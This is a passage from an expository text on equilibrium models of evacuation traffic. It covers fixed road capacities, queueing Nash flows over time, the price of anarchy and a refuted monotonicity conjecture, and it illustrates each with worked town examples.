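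Their definition has an odd consequence for drivers who already have a place on a full road. *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (Graf and Harks, 2022) describes a single road that leads to a fork with a fast branch and a slow one. When the first road is full, no route has spare room on every road, so any division of the drivers between the branches is an equilibrium, even one with everybody on the slow branch. Bernstein and Smith had proposed a different rule, under which a small group of drivers gives up its old places before it looks for new ones. Drivers on the slow branch can then take back their places on the first road and move to the fast branch.

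EGRES works like the second rule, since a player who switches gives up all its own places first. But its players are entire neighbourhoods, each of which may move hundreds of cars at once. Such a joint move is unrealistic when each driver is a separate player. Smith had earlier allowed large groups to switch together and found that some networks then have no equilibrium.

If each traveller is instead assumed to be negligibly small, the game may have no equilibrium. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) uses a penalty much like the one in EGRES, but for a continuous crowd instead of countable vehicles, so a single traveller adds nothing measurable to the load. If a fast road is exactly full, one more person can always join it without overloading it, so a full road is not in equilibrium. If the road has room to spare, more people switch to it, and if it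 is over its limit, everybody leaves. There is no equilibrium unless congestion slows the road enough to make it unattractive before it fills up. EGRES avoids this problem because it counts whole vehicles, so a twenty-first car overloads a road limited to 20 cars a minute.

Limits are also hard to combine with queues. Suppose 20 cars a minute reach a fork, each branch lets through 10 a minute, and both lead into a tunnel that may hold only so many cars at once. If all the drivers take the same branch, whichever it is, a queue forms there and 10 cars a minute reach the tunnel, which stays within its limit. If the drivers split evenly, no queue forms, 20 cars a minute arrive and the tunnel exceeds its limit. Graf and Harks use an example of this kind to refute an earlier claim that such networks always have an equilibrium. The proof of that claim assumed that a mixture of two permissible traffic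 patterns is itself permissible. The proof in EGRES does not depend on mixtures because it compares only a finite number of outcomes.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

The best equilibrium is optimal, but others can be much worse, and in the two-household example the gap widens as the neighbourhoods grow. Suppose each origin has *d* households instead of one. If neighbourhood 0 sends its vehicles through the junction, one per step, neighbourhood 1 has to wait until they have all gone, so all 2*d* households leave one after another and the total is 2*d*² + 3*d*. If neighbourhood 0 uses its own road instead, both neighbourhoods leave at the same time and the total is *d*² + 3*d*. With 100 households each, the totals are 20,300 and 10,300, and the ratio approaches 2 as *d* grows. The worse outcome is again an equilibrium because neighbourhood 0 gains nothing by switching to its own road.

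Islam and colleagues build larger networks of this sort. At level *l* there are *l* neighbourhoods with *d* households each, and every route in use takes 2*l* − 1 steps to drive. In the bad equilibrium, the neighbourhoods leave one after another, because any route that would let a later one start sooner crosses roads that earlier ones have filled. In the optimum, they all leave together on separate routes. The ratio of the two totals is

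( *l* + (4*l* − 3)/*d* ) / ( 1 + (4*l* − 3)/*d* )

and it approaches *l* when *d* is much larger than *l*. With ten neighbourhoods of 1,000 households each, it is already 9.7.

The network at level *l* has *n* = 4*l* − 2 junctions, including origins and safe places, so *l* = (*n* + 2)/4. Islam and colleagues write that the price of anarchy is O(*n*), which normally means that it grows no faster than *n*. Their construction instead proves that it can grow at least in proportion to *n*, which is a lower bound on the worst case. They do not prove a matching upper bound for EGRES.

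When confluence is a rule of the game, as in EPG, equilibria can be far worse, even with only two neighbourhoods. Suppose their routes meet at a junction, from which two roads lead to safety: a wide one that could take everybody at once and a narrow one that takes one vehicle per step. If both neighbourhoods use the narrow road, neither gains by switching alone, because their routes would then separate after meeting and both would get the penalty. In Islam and colleagues' simplest network of this type, everybody could be safe after 2 steps. With 1,000 households, the average in the bad equilibrium is about 500 steps, a ratio of about 250.

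In general, the price of anarchy for this family of networks is (*M* + 2*τ* − 5)/4, where *M* is the number of households and *τ* the sum of all transit times. Islam and colleagues also prove an upper bound of *M* − 1 + *τ* for equilibria without penalties. Nobody can reach safety in less than one step. In equilibrium, nobody leaves later than step *M* − 1, because on confluent routes each other vehicle can block at most one departure step, and no route takes longer than *τ*. Together, the formula and the bound show that the worst-case price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of households plus the total transit time.

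This bound results more from the rule than from drivers' selfishness. The drivers in the example all want to use the wide road, and only a penalty for being the first to do so stops them. An official who puts up confluent signs can move both neighbourhoods to the wide road together. In EGRES, either neighbourhood could switch by itself.

### Letting one neighbourhood choose at a time

To find an equilibrium, Islam and colleagues first work out one neighbourhood's best response, which is its best route and timetable when all the others have fixed theirs.

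Since the routes already chosen are confluent, they form trees that each lead to a safe place. A new route can either avoid the existing routes all the way to a safe place or join one at a junction and follow it from there. The algorithm therefore ignores every road that leaves a junction already on a tree, except the road that is part of the tree.

The quickest route is not always the best, as the example of ten households with a narrow road and a wide one showed. So the algorithm tries every capacity that occurs on the remaining roads. For each capacity, it drops the narrower roads and finds the quickest path to every safe place and to every junction where the new route could join a tree. It needs only the quickest path because a slower one of the same width can never be better. For each candidate, it then sends out as many vehicles as will fit at each step, starting at step 0. On roads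 shared with other neighbourhoods, it counts only the capacity still free when the vehicles would arrive. The candidate with the lowest total evacuation time is the best response.

The Sequential Action Algorithm runs this calculation once for each neighbourhood, in a given order. The first neighbourhood chooses as if nobody else lived in the region, and each later one takes the earlier choices as given. Nobody revises a choice afterwards, but the result is still an equilibrium among confluent routes. If a neighbourhood could do better once all the others had chosen, its better option would fit around everyone's vehicles. That option would also have fitted around the earlier neighbourhoods' vehicles alone, so the neighbourhood would have picked it at its turn. Later neighbourhoods can't make an earlier choice worse, because they would be penalised themselves for overloading a road.

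The order thus works as a priority list. Suppose the town's 600 cars come from two neighbourhoods, North with 500 and South with 100, each with its own access to both roads. If North chooses first, it fills the highway until minute 25, and South does best on the back road. The total is 14,250 car-minutes, the same as under the plan. If South chooses first, it takes the highway from minute 0 to minute 5. North must then send all its cars by one road, and the highway is still better than the back road, even with a five-minute wait. All cars then use the highway, the total rises to 15,000 car-minutes, and the last car is safe at minute 40. South's average evacuation time is 12.5 minutes when it goes first and 30 minutes when it goes second.

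Both outcomes are equilibria, and their totals differ by only 5%, but the order makes a much larger difference to the people of South.

### Virginia Beach and Harris County

Islam and colleagues ran the algorithm on two real road networks with synthetic populations, using two-minute time steps and 30 random orders for each network. They compared each equilibrium with a lower bound on the best possible total because their solver could not find the exact optimum.

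| | Virginia Beach | Harris County |
|---|---|---|
| Players (origins) | 501 | 374 |
| Households | about 165,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Time limit | 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Mean ratio to the lower bound | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Standard deviation of the ratio | 0.006 | 0.069 |
| Average run time of the algorithm | 14 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Run time of the solver | 28 minutes | 56 minutes |

The algorithm is only modestly faster here, but its advantage grows as the time steps get finer, because it only records the places that other neighbourhoods have taken and needs no time-expanded network. With one-minute steps, it took 20 minutes for Virginia Beach and 36 minutes for Harris County.

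The order made almost no difference in Virginia Beach but a large one in Harris County. In the earlier study by Islam and colleagues, the 30 ratios for Harris County ranged from 1.06 to 1.36, with a mean of 1.18. The solver came within 4.5% of the optimum, so the true ratios are at most slightly lower, and the worst of the 30 equilibria was still about 1.3 times the optimum.

The price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, which 30 random orders are unlikely to include, so these figures do not show that selfish choices do little harm in the two places. For Harris County, they show that the price of anarchy is at least about 1.3 under the confluence rule. They also show that a planner can find a good equilibrium with little computation by trying many orders and keeping the best.

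The time steps may also make the equilibrium look closer to the optimum than it is. Each transit time in the model is a whole number of steps and at least one, so with two-minute steps even a single city block takes at least two minutes to drive. Extra driving time in both the equilibrium and optimal averages moves their ratio towards 1. If an average of 60 minutes in equilibrium and 40 in the optimum both rise by 30 minutes, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.29.

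### Neighbourhoods, constant driving times and missing queues

An equilibrium between neighbourhoods is not necessarily one between households. When South chooses first in the 600-car town, the last car from North reaches safety at minute 40 while the back road stands empty. The household in that car could take the back road at minute 0 and be safe at minute 25 without delaying anyone, and in a real town it would. In the game, North stays on the highway because it would lose by moving all its cars to the back road. The price of anarchy also does not include the delay caused by requiring each neighbourhood to use one route. If all 600 cars belonged to a single player, the best plan the game allows would send them all down the highway, and the price of anarchy would be 1, even though the total would be 750 car-minutes above the plan that uses both roads.

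The price of anarchy in EGRES therefore compares two arrangements that both follow the one-route rule, and both include any time lost to that rule. The equilibria for Virginia Beach and Harris County also allow only confluent routes. A neighbourhood there may have a better route that crosses another's and then separates from it, so the algorithm's result is not necessarily an equilibrium of EGRES as Islam and colleagues define it.

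The model assumes constant transit times, but real traffic slows down before a road is full. If one neighbourhood's cars slow down another's, a switch that helps the first can hurt the second without overloading any road, so the proof that the optimum is an equilibrium no longer works. Islam and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium still exists in that case and whether their bounds hold. The assumption can have a large effect in practice, as the 76% error in the same group's 2022 study of Harris County showed.

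Ordinary roads have no such penalty. Islam and colleagues assume that evacuees cannot wait on the roads and must therefore time their departures to avoid an overload. In real life, a driver who leaves too early joins a queue and makes the cars behind wait a little longer, but does not cause a disaster for everyone who uses the road that day.

An equilibrium under fixed limits therefore resembles a booking system more than uncontrolled traffic. Each neighbourhood has to know how many places are free on every road along its route at each minute. Someone has to keep that record and hold back cars that have no place, for instance at checkpoints or by closing ramps. In the 600-car town, the penalty for breaking the timetable would have to be at least as bad as a 15-minute delay for the first driver on the back road.

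## Equilibrium when traffic queues

On an ordinary road, drivers who find no free place join a queue. The economist William Vickrey modelled congestion this way in 1969 for a single bottleneck, and traffic researchers still use his model. Mathematicians now understand the model's equilibria well on whole networks where all traffic has the same destination.

### How a queue grows and empties

The model treats traffic as a continuous stream. Let *f*(*t*) be the number of cars a minute that reach a road at time *t*, and *z*(*t*) the number waiting to enter it. The queue changes at the rate

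*z*′(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − *ν* while cars are waiting,

*z*′(*t*) = the larger of *f*(*t*) − *ν* and 0 when none are.

As in the 600-car example, a car that reaches the road at time *t* gets to the far end at

*T*(*t*) = *t* + *z*(*t*)/*ν* + *τ*.

While there is a queue, *T* therefore increases at the rate 1 + (*f* − *ν*)/*ν* = *f*/*ν*. If 30 cars a minute reach a road that can take 20, two drivers who join the queue one minute apart get to the far end a minute and a half apart. Since *T* never decreases, no car overtakes another on the same road.

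The queue takes up no space in this model, however long it gets. Koch and Skutella put the queue at the exit of the road in one version of their work and at the entrance in another. A driver arrives at the same time either way, because the drive takes *τ* minutes whether it comes before or after the wait.

### Taking the fastest route

Let *ℓ*(*w*, *m*) be the earliest time at which a driver who leaves the origin at minute *m* can reach junction *w*. At the origin itself this is *m*. For any other junction,

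*ℓ*(*w*, *m*) = the smallest value of *T*ₑ(*ℓ*(*v*, *m*)) over all roads *e* leading from a junction *v* to *w*.

Each *T*ₑ applies when the driver reaches road *e*, so the formula counts the queue the driver will meet there, not the one that exists when they leave home. In a Nash flow over time, cars enter a road only when it gives the smallest value, meaning it lies on a fastest route.

This condition follows from the definition of an equilibrium. Each driver is a negligible part of the stream, so a driver who changes route does not affect any queue. Someone on a slower route could switch to a fastest one and arrive at the time the formula gives, while someone already on a fastest route has nothing to gain by switching. In equilibrium, drivers who leave at the same moment therefore arrive at the same moment, as if Wardrop's first principle held separately for each departure time.

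Koch and Skutella prove that traffic is in equilibrium exactly when no driver overtakes another anywhere in the network. If a driver who left later reaches safety before one who left earlier, the earlier driver could have taken the later one's route, stayed ahead at every queue, and arrived no later than the other did. So the earlier driver was not on a fastest route, and the traffic was not in equilibrium.

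In equilibrium, cars reach safety in the order they left, and a driver's journey depends only on the drivers who left earlier. A modeller can therefore assign drivers in order of departure without revising earlier assignments. In the game with fixed road limits, someone had to decide which neighbourhood chose first, but here the departure times determine the order.

### Building the equilibrium in phases

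Koch and Skutella build the equilibrium by looking at how it changes from one departure to the next. Let *r*(*w*) be the number of minutes by which arrival at junction *w* moves back when a driver leaves one minute later. Of the cars that leave in a given minute, let *x*ₑ be the number that will use road *e*. These numbers *x*ₑ form an ordinary steady flow from the origin to safety, with no time in it, which Koch and Skutella call a thin flow. At the origin *r* is 1. Every road from *v* to *w* that drivers use must satisfy

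*r*(*w*) = *x*ₑ/*ν*ₑ if the road has a queue,

*r*(*w*) = the larger of *r*(*v*) and *x*ₑ/*ν*ₑ if it has none,

and no other road that lies on a fastest route may give a smaller value.

Cars in a queue enter the road at *ν*ₑ a minute, so *x*ₑ cars take *x*ₑ/*ν*ₑ minutes to pass, however far apart they were when they joined the queue. On a road without a queue, cars keep the spacing they had at *v* unless there are too many, in which case a queue starts to form.

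During a phase, the same roads lie on fastest routes and the same roads have queues, so these rates stay the same and every queue grows or shrinks at a constant rate. The phase ends when journeys on the routes in use become so slow that another route is just as fast, when a queue empties, or when the number of cars leaving per minute changes. The modeller works out which happens first, jumps to that moment and solves for a new thin flow.

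### The town with 1,200 cars

In the town with 600 cars, the surge ended after 20 minutes and nobody had a reason to use the back road. Suppose instead that 30 cars a minute leave for 40 minutes, 1,200 in all, and that stragglers then follow at 5 a minute for half an hour.

At first everyone takes the highway. Cars arrive at 30 a minute and the road can carry 20, so *r* is 1.5 and a driver who leaves at minute *m* reaches safety at minute 10 + 1.5*m*. The back road would get the same driver to safety at minute 25 + *m*. The two times are equal for a driver who leaves at minute 30, when 300 cars are waiting for the highway and the trip takes 25 minutes by either road.

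From then on, drivers use both roads and are indifferent between them. The only equilibrium split is 20 cars a minute on the highway and 10 on the back road, which makes *r* equal to 1 on each. If 21 took the highway, its queue would grow and the next drivers would do better on the back road. If 19 took it, the highway would get faster while a queue formed on the back road.

When only 5 cars a minute are leaving, they all take the highway again. The queue there shrinks by 15 cars a minute, so until it clears at minute 60, a driver who leaves a minute later arrives only 15 seconds later.

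| Departure | Cars leaving per minute | Highway | Back road | Cars waiting for the highway | Journey in minutes | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 0 to 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 to 300 | 10 to 25 | The back road becomes as fast |
| Minutes 30 to 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 300 | 25 | Fewer cars leave |
| Minutes 40 to 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 300 to 0 | 25 to 10 | The queue empties |
| Minutes 60 to 70 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | The last car leaves |

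When drivers choose routes selfishly, the last of the 1,200 cars reaches safety at minute 65. The drivers leave the back road empty for half an hour, until the wait for the highway reaches 15 minutes. A planner who used the back road from the start could get all the cars to safety by minute 55.

### Existence and uniqueness

The construction works only if every phase has a thin flow. Cominetti, Correa and Larré (2014) proved in *Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queueing Networks* that every phase has one. For any division of the cars among the roads, they compute the delays it causes and consider the divisions that use only the fastest roads under those delays. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some division uses only the roads that are fastest under the delays it causes itself. The values *r*(*w*) are the same for every such division.

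An equilibrium therefore exists whenever all cars travel from one origin to one destination and the number leaving per minute changes in steps. Cominetti and colleagues also prove existence for far more general departure patterns and for many origins and destinations, but that proof does not give a method for finding the equilibrium.

Finding the equilibrium may be hard even with one origin and one destination. When Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch reviewed the question in 2021, nobody had shown that the number of phases in a given period is always finite, or found a method that computes the next phase quickly on every network. Kaiser (2020), in *Computation of Dynamic Equilibria in Series-Parallel Networks*, gives a fast method for computing thin flows on networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side.

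The routes in an equilibrium need not be unique. If the town had two identical back roads with room to spare, drivers could divide between them in any way without affecting anyone's arrival time. Cominetti and colleagues proved, however, that journey times are unique among equilibria that meet a technical condition on how traffic rates change. Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch removed the condition in *Continuity, Uniqueness and Long-Term Behavior of Nash Flows Over Time* (2021), and their proof appeared in *Operations Research* in 2026.

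In an evacuation, every equilibrium therefore gets the same number of people to safety by each moment. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are then equal, whether the measure is completion time, total evacuation time or deadline throughput. Unlike in the two-household example with fixed limits, an authority cannot improve the outcome by moving people to a better equilibrium. It has to change something else, such as a road's capacity, departure times or drivers' objectives.

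Olver and colleagues also prove that a small disturbance has a small effect. Suppose 20 extra cars join the highway queue in the town at minute 10. The queue then reaches 300 cars, and drivers start using the back road, at minute 28 instead of minute 30. From minute 30 on, journeys take as long as they would have without the extra cars. Without this property, a model would be of little use for prediction, because nobody knows the capacity of a real road exactly.

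These results extend to several origins with given departure rates if all the traffic has the same destination. An evacuation meets this condition if people only want to leave the danger zone, because the modeller can connect every exit to one artificial destination. The condition fails if each family is driving to its own relatives.

### Where the queues end up

The capacity of a network is the smallest total capacity of any set of roads that includes at least one from every route. For the town it is 30 cars a minute, the combined capacity of its two roads. In *Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks*, Cominetti, Correa and Olver (2021) proved that if cars leave at a constant rate no higher than the network's capacity, all queues stop changing after a finite time. In the town this happens at minute 30.

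Before Cominetti, Correa and Olver proved this result, nobody knew whether the queues stay bounded. They also show that selfish drivers can temporarily send traffic to a bottleneck at many times its capacity, with no upper limit on the multiple. Some queues grow, disappear and grow again.

If cars leave faster than the network can carry them, some queues must keep growing. Olver and colleagues prove that the queues eventually grow at constant rates, and that only one set of rates is possible. With 45 cars a minute leaving the town, drivers start using the back road at minute 12. From then on, 30 a minute go to the highway and 15 to the back road, and the wait for each road gets half a minute longer every minute. Both roads are full, so selfish drivers use all the available capacity in the long run.

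An evacuation may end before queues settle into their long-run pattern. In the 600-car town, the last driver leaves at minute 20, ten minutes before the queues would have settled. The loss from selfish routing occurs before drivers spread out, and the theorems on long-run behaviour do not cover that period.

These results also depend on drivers caring only about time. In *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls* (Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch, 2026), drivers minimise the sum of their travel time and the tolls on their route. A toll could also represent a fixed dislike of a road, such as a mountain pass at night. With tolls, drivers can overtake others by paying more. Queues stay bounded if cars leave at a rate below the network's capacity, but on some networks their lengths never become constant.

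### From a stream to single cars

Sering, Vargas Koch and Ziemke (2021) connected this stream to real cars in *Convergence of a Packet Routing Model to Flows Over Time*, using a model in which separate vehicles move in time steps. They proved that its traffic approaches the continuous flow as the vehicles and the steps get smaller, even with many origins and destinations. The vehicle game therefore has approximate equilibria, in which no driver can gain more than a little by switching. An exact equilibrium may not exist in that game when there are several origins and destinations.

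That result does not show that equilibria of the vehicle game resemble those of the stream. The result of Olver and colleagues on small disturbances does not show this either, because it allows only a finite number of disturbances, while drivers of indivisible cars depart slightly from the ideal all the time. Mathematicians have since shown that, for traffic with a common destination, the equilibria of the vehicle game approach the Nash flow over time as the vehicles shrink. The patterns that arise when drivers settle for a route slightly slower than the best also approach this flow as the time they are willing to lose shrinks.

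These results describe a limit and do not give the size of the error for a given number of cars. The error may be large for a few dozen people at a narrow door.

### When a queue fills the road behind it

By minute 30, 300 cars are waiting for the highway. If each needs about 7 metres, a single-lane queue is 2.1 kilometres long and may well block a junction that drivers need for another route. The basic model leaves out this effect, called spillback, because its queues take up no space.

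Sering and Vargas Koch added spillback in 2019. In their version, as Kaiser describes it, each road can hold only a limited amount of traffic. When a road is full, congestion spreads back across the junction to the roads that lead into it. Phases and thin flows can still describe the equilibria, with adjusted equations.

Spillback can keep drivers from using a road at all. Suppose everyone leaves the town by the same single-lane street, which ends at a fork between the back road and a ramp to the highway. The ramp has room for 200 waiting cars. It is full at minute 20, and the line then extends back into the street. A driver who reaches the fork has at most 200 cars ahead on the ramp, so the highway takes at most 20 minutes from there, while the back road takes 25. Every driver therefore takes the ramp, and the back road stays empty.

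A driver who leaves at minute 35 spends 27.5 minutes on the journey. The back road would take only 25, but the cars queued in the street block the way to it. The last of the 1,200 cars reaches safety at minute 70 instead of 65. As long as 30 cars a minute set out, the line in the street grows by 10 cars a minute, even though the two roads together could carry them all. The proof that queues stop growing when the roads have enough capacity therefore does not apply to roads of limited length. If the ramp had room for more than 300 cars, drivers would start using the back road at minute 30, as in the basic model.

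### Queues that drivers foresee and queues that they see

Graf, Harks and Sering (2020) studied drivers who, unlike those in a Nash flow over time, choose routes based on current queues, and called the result an instantaneous dynamic equilibrium. Koch and Skutella mention an earlier model of this kind, by Ran, Boyce and LeBlanc, in which drivers take the route that is fastest at current travel times and may switch if another becomes faster.

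When the queue is at the origin, as in the town, the two kinds of driver behave alike because they see the queue they will join. They behave differently if the bottleneck is further away. Suppose the highway is wide but ends, 10 minutes from town, at a bridge that takes 20 cars a minute. Drivers with foresight still start using the back road at minute 30, since it does not matter whether they wait before the drive or after it.

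Drivers who choose a route by the current queue respond to congestion too late. Someone leaving at minute 35 sees 250 cars at the bridge and expects a journey of 22.5 minutes, but finds 350 cars on arrival and takes 27.5. The visible wait does not reach 15 minutes, the point at which the back road is as fast, until minute 40. The surge is over by then, so all 1,200 cars take the highway and the last reaches safety at minute 70. Stragglers make the opposite mistake. A driver who leaves at minute 50 sees 400 cars at the bridge and chooses the 25-minute back road. The highway would have taken 20 minutes, because half the queue would have cleared before the driver reached it.

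For an evacuation that people go through once in their lives, the instantaneous equilibrium seems more plausible than the Nash flow over time, at least where jams form far from home. To foresee a queue, a driver has to know how many cars left earlier and which way they went. Evacuees cannot learn this from earlier trips, and the most reliable information they can get from a phone or the radio is where traffic is standing now. In a building or a small town, where people can see the whole queue before they choose, the Nash flow over time describes their choices equally well and is easier to analyse. Neither equilibrium describes a driver who takes the usual road without checking the traffic.

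Some evacuees will have forecasts, and Graf, Harks, Kollias and Merkl have developed a more general model in which drivers choose routes based on predicted queues. But a forecast can become wrong because drivers act on it. If everyone about to leave at minute 35 hears that the highway will take 27.5 minutes and the back road 25, they will all take the back road, and a queue will form there instead. Only the journey times of a Nash flow over time remain correct after everyone has acted on them.

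## How much worse equilibrium is than the best plan

When traffic queues, all equilibria have brought the same number of people to safety at any given moment, so each measure gives a single ratio between equilibrium and the best plan. For the number of people safe by a deadline, this ratio has no upper limit. For completion time, mathematicians have proved a limit of about 1.58 on some kinds of network but have not proved one for networks in general.

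### How the loss changes with the size of the surge

In the town with two roads, 30 cars a minute set out. The highway can carry 20 a minute and the back road 10. The gap between the equilibrium and the best plan depends on the number of cars.

| Cars | Last car safe in equilibrium | Last car safe under the plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | minute 25 | minute 25 | 1.00 |
| 600 | minute 40 | minute 35 | 1.14 |
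| 900 | minute 55 | minute 45 | 1.22 |
| 1,200 | minute 65 | minute 55 | 1.18 |
| 12,000 | minute 425 | minute 415 | 1.02 |

With 300 cars, even a planner would not use the back road, because it is too long. From 900 cars on, the gap stays at 10 minutes. Cars start arriving by the back road at minute 25 under the plan but only at minute 55 in equilibrium. By then the plan is 300 cars ahead, which the two roads together need 10 minutes to carry. This fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time in a longer evacuation. Correa and colleagues note that the ratio for completion time always tends to 1 as the amount of traffic grows, because traffic that leaves at a constant rate eventually settles into an efficient pattern.

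The loss comes from differences in driving time. Koch and Skutella prove that if all routes take equally long when there are no queues, then at every moment the equilibrium has evacuated as many people as any plan could have. Drivers then have no reason to wait for one road while an equally fast one has room. In the town, they have a reason to wait whenever the queue would delay them by less than the extra 15 minutes the back road takes.

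### No upper limit for deadlines

Koch and Skutella use a main street that narrows at every turn-off to show that the loss in deadline throughput can be arbitrarily large. In a version with two turn-offs, 40 cars a minute leave a town for two hours. The street can carry 40 cars a minute as far as the forest road turn-off, 20 from there to the river road turn-off, and 10 from there to safety. Driving along the street takes almost no time, but the forest road takes 90 minutes and the river road 60.

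At first everyone stays on the street, and a queue forms wherever it narrows. A driver who leaves at minute *m* passes the first narrowing at minute 2*m* and the second at minute 4*m*, and is then safe. The same driver would reach safety at minute 2*m* + 60 by the river road and at minute *m* + 90 by the forest road. The street is fastest until *m* = 30, when all three times are equal, so nobody turns off for the first half hour. The 1,200 cars that leave in that time fill the way out until minute 120.

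| Way out | Cars a minute | Driving time | Safe by minute 120 in equilibrium | Safe by minute 120 under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 10 | almost none | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| River road | 10 | 60 minutes | 0 | 600 |
| Forest road | 20 | 90 minutes | 0 | 600 |

The planner uses all three roads from the start and gets out twice as many cars by minute 120. Adding another turn-off at the town end makes the ratio larger. If 80 cars a minute leave, on a street wide enough for them, and the new side road carries 40 cars a minute and takes 105 minutes to drive, then all three side roads become worth taking at minute 15, when 1,200 cars have again left by the street. The plan gets another 600 cars out by minute 120, while the equilibrium gets out no more than before. Each further turn-off of this kind adds 0.5 to the ratio.

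This is mathematically possible, but the roads it requires soon become unrealistic. For a ratio of 10, the street needs 18 turn-offs and must carry about 2.6 million cars a minute where it leaves the town. Koch and Skutella also consider networks in which every road has the same capacity and the wide stretches consist of parallel roads. In their example of such a network, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of the number of roads, and a ratio of 5 requires more than 3,500 roads.

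Measured by completion time, the equilibrium in the same town is much closer to the best plan. If only the first 1,200 cars need to leave, the last is safe at minute 120 in equilibrium and at minute 90 under the best plan, a ratio of 1.33. The equilibrium can do very badly against a deadline that falls when the long roads would have delivered a great many cars at once, whereas completion time allows it to catch up.

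The two measures can differ even more if people have different destinations. Koch and Skutella's example is a ring of three one-way roads, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Suppose each road carries 10 cars a minute and takes one minute to drive, and 1,000 cars in each town set out at once. A's cars are going to C, B's to A and C's to B, so every car passes through one other town. In equilibrium, the first car from A reaches B after a minute and finds 990 of B's own cars still waiting. It gets to C at minute 101, and no car reaches its destination earlier. Under a plan that let only five cars a minute leave each town, the first cars would arrive at minute 2 and almost 1,500 would have arrived by minute 101. But the last car in equilibrium arrives at minute 201, and no plan can finish sooner. In Koch and Skutella's version, the queues are endless from the start, so nobody ever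 arrives.

### Where the factor of 1.58 comes from

Koch and Skutella conjectured that when all traffic has one origin and one destination, the ratio of equilibrium completion time to the best plan's never exceeds some constant. Correa and colleagues came close to proving this, with a result that covers every such network in which the planner's streams start out at the same total rate as the selfish drivers.

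In their proof, Correa and colleagues show that the equilibrium finishes later than the plan by at most the number of cars in the queues that the last driver meets, divided by the departure rate. In the town with 1,200 cars, the last driver finds 300 cars waiting for the highway. At 30 departures a minute, the bound is 10 minutes, which is exactly the gap between the plan's finish at minute 55 and the equilibrium's at minute 65.

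It remains to limit how many cars can be waiting. Suppose *u* cars a minute arrive at a single bottleneck that spreads them out, so that two drivers who leave a minute apart get through *r* minutes apart. The queue then grows by *u*·(1 − 1/*r*) cars for each minute of departures. In the same time, the moment of arrival moves back by *r* minutes. The queue therefore contains at most

*u*·(1 − 1/*r*)/*r*

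cars for every minute that has passed when the last driver arrives. This expression is largest at *r* = 2, when the road can take half the cars that want to use it, and its value there is *u*/4. The gap between equilibrium and plan is then at most a quarter of the equilibrium's completion time, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

A route may have several bottlenecks in a row, and the queues at all of them count. If no route passes through more than *m* junctions, including the origin and the safe place, the quarter becomes (1 − 1/*m*)ᵐ. This is 0.30 for three junctions and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as *m* grows. The ratio is therefore at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58.

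Correa and colleagues also show that the limit cannot be lowered. In their worst case, again a street with turn-offs, each stretch is narrower than the one before by a factor of *m*/(*m* − 1) instead of 2. With ten junctions the ratio is 1.54.

On networks of separate parallel routes, such as the town's two roads, the largest possible ratio is 4/3. This holds without any condition on departure rates, and the town's ratio of 1.22 is below that maximum.

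A smaller example by Correa and colleagues, restated here in cars and minutes, reaches 4/3 in a different way. Four hundred cars leave at 20 a minute. They can go through junction U, on a narrow road that carries 10 cars a minute and then a wide road that takes 10 minutes to drive, or through junction V, where the wide road comes first. Driving a narrow road takes no time. If the planner sends half the cars each way, no queue forms and everyone is safe by minute 30.

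Suppose a short link from U to V now lets drivers combine the two narrow roads. At first they lose no time by doing so. Everybody does it, queues build up, and the last driver waits 10 minutes at each narrow road and is safe at minute 40. If the authorities closed the link, the drivers would divide evenly and finish at minute 30, as under the plan. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox, after Dietrich Braess, who described it for steady traffic in 1968.

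### The conjecture that would have covered every network

The condition on departure rates is restrictive because a planner may prefer to send people off more slowly than they would leave by themselves. If the town had only 200 cars, the fastest plan would use the highway alone, at 20 cars a minute, while the drivers would set out at 30 a minute. Correa and colleagues' general inequality covers such cases, but its guarantee weakens quickly. When drivers leave at twice the planner's rate, the guaranteed limit rises from 1.58 to about 3.8, and at 2.72 times the planner's rate there may be no guarantee.

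To close this gap, Correa and colleagues proposed the monotonicity conjecture. It concerns a fixed number of people who leave one place at a constant rate and choose their routes selfishly. According to the conjecture, if they left at a higher rate, the last of them would arrive no later.

If the conjecture is true, slowing departures to the planner's rate cannot make the last arrival earlier. At that rate the completion time is at most 1.58 times the planner's, so the same bound would hold for the original completion time.

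It seems obvious that traffic departing at a faster rate should finish no later, and the first tests supported this. Correa and colleagues compared three slightly different departure rates on the five-road network of Braess's paradox, using two amounts of traffic and all 1,024 combinations of two capacities and two transit times for each road. The faster departures finished no later in every case.

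The conjecture is nevertheless false. On at least one network, the last person gets out later when people set out faster. José Correa, one of the three who proposed the conjecture, wrote up a counterexample in October 2026. Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* that the counterexample disproves the conjecture for general networks but leaves it open for series-parallel ones, which consist only of roads joined end to end or side by side.

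The refutation removes the argument that extended the limit of 1.58 to every network with one origin and one destination. The theorem for equal departure rates still holds. The refutation alone does not show that any network has a ratio above 1.58, because an equilibrium can get slower when departures speed up and still finish within that limit. According to Graf and colleagues, writing in November 2026, limits that hold for networks of any shape are known only if the planner may adjust some capacities. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich proved such a result before Correa and colleagues did. If every road's capacity is cut to the rate at which the best plan uses it, selfish drivers finish within 1.58 times the original optimum.

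Two other conjectures by Correa and colleagues would also imply the general limit, and the failure of monotonicity does not settle either. The simpler one is that every driver's journey, measured from departure, is shorter than the time the planner needs to get everybody out. In the town with 1,200 cars, the longest journey takes 25 minutes and the planner needs 55.

The refutation also matters for total evacuation time. Where monotonicity holds, the limit of 1.58 applies to every arrival. The hundredth car to reach safety in equilibrium, for example, arrives at most 1.58 times as late as the hundredth car under the plan. The sum of the arrival times therefore obeys the same limit. Without monotonicity, Bhaskar et al. still show that the ratio for total evacuation time is at most twice the ratio for completion time, but this helps only where the completion-time ratio has a known limit.

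### Networks on which the limit still holds

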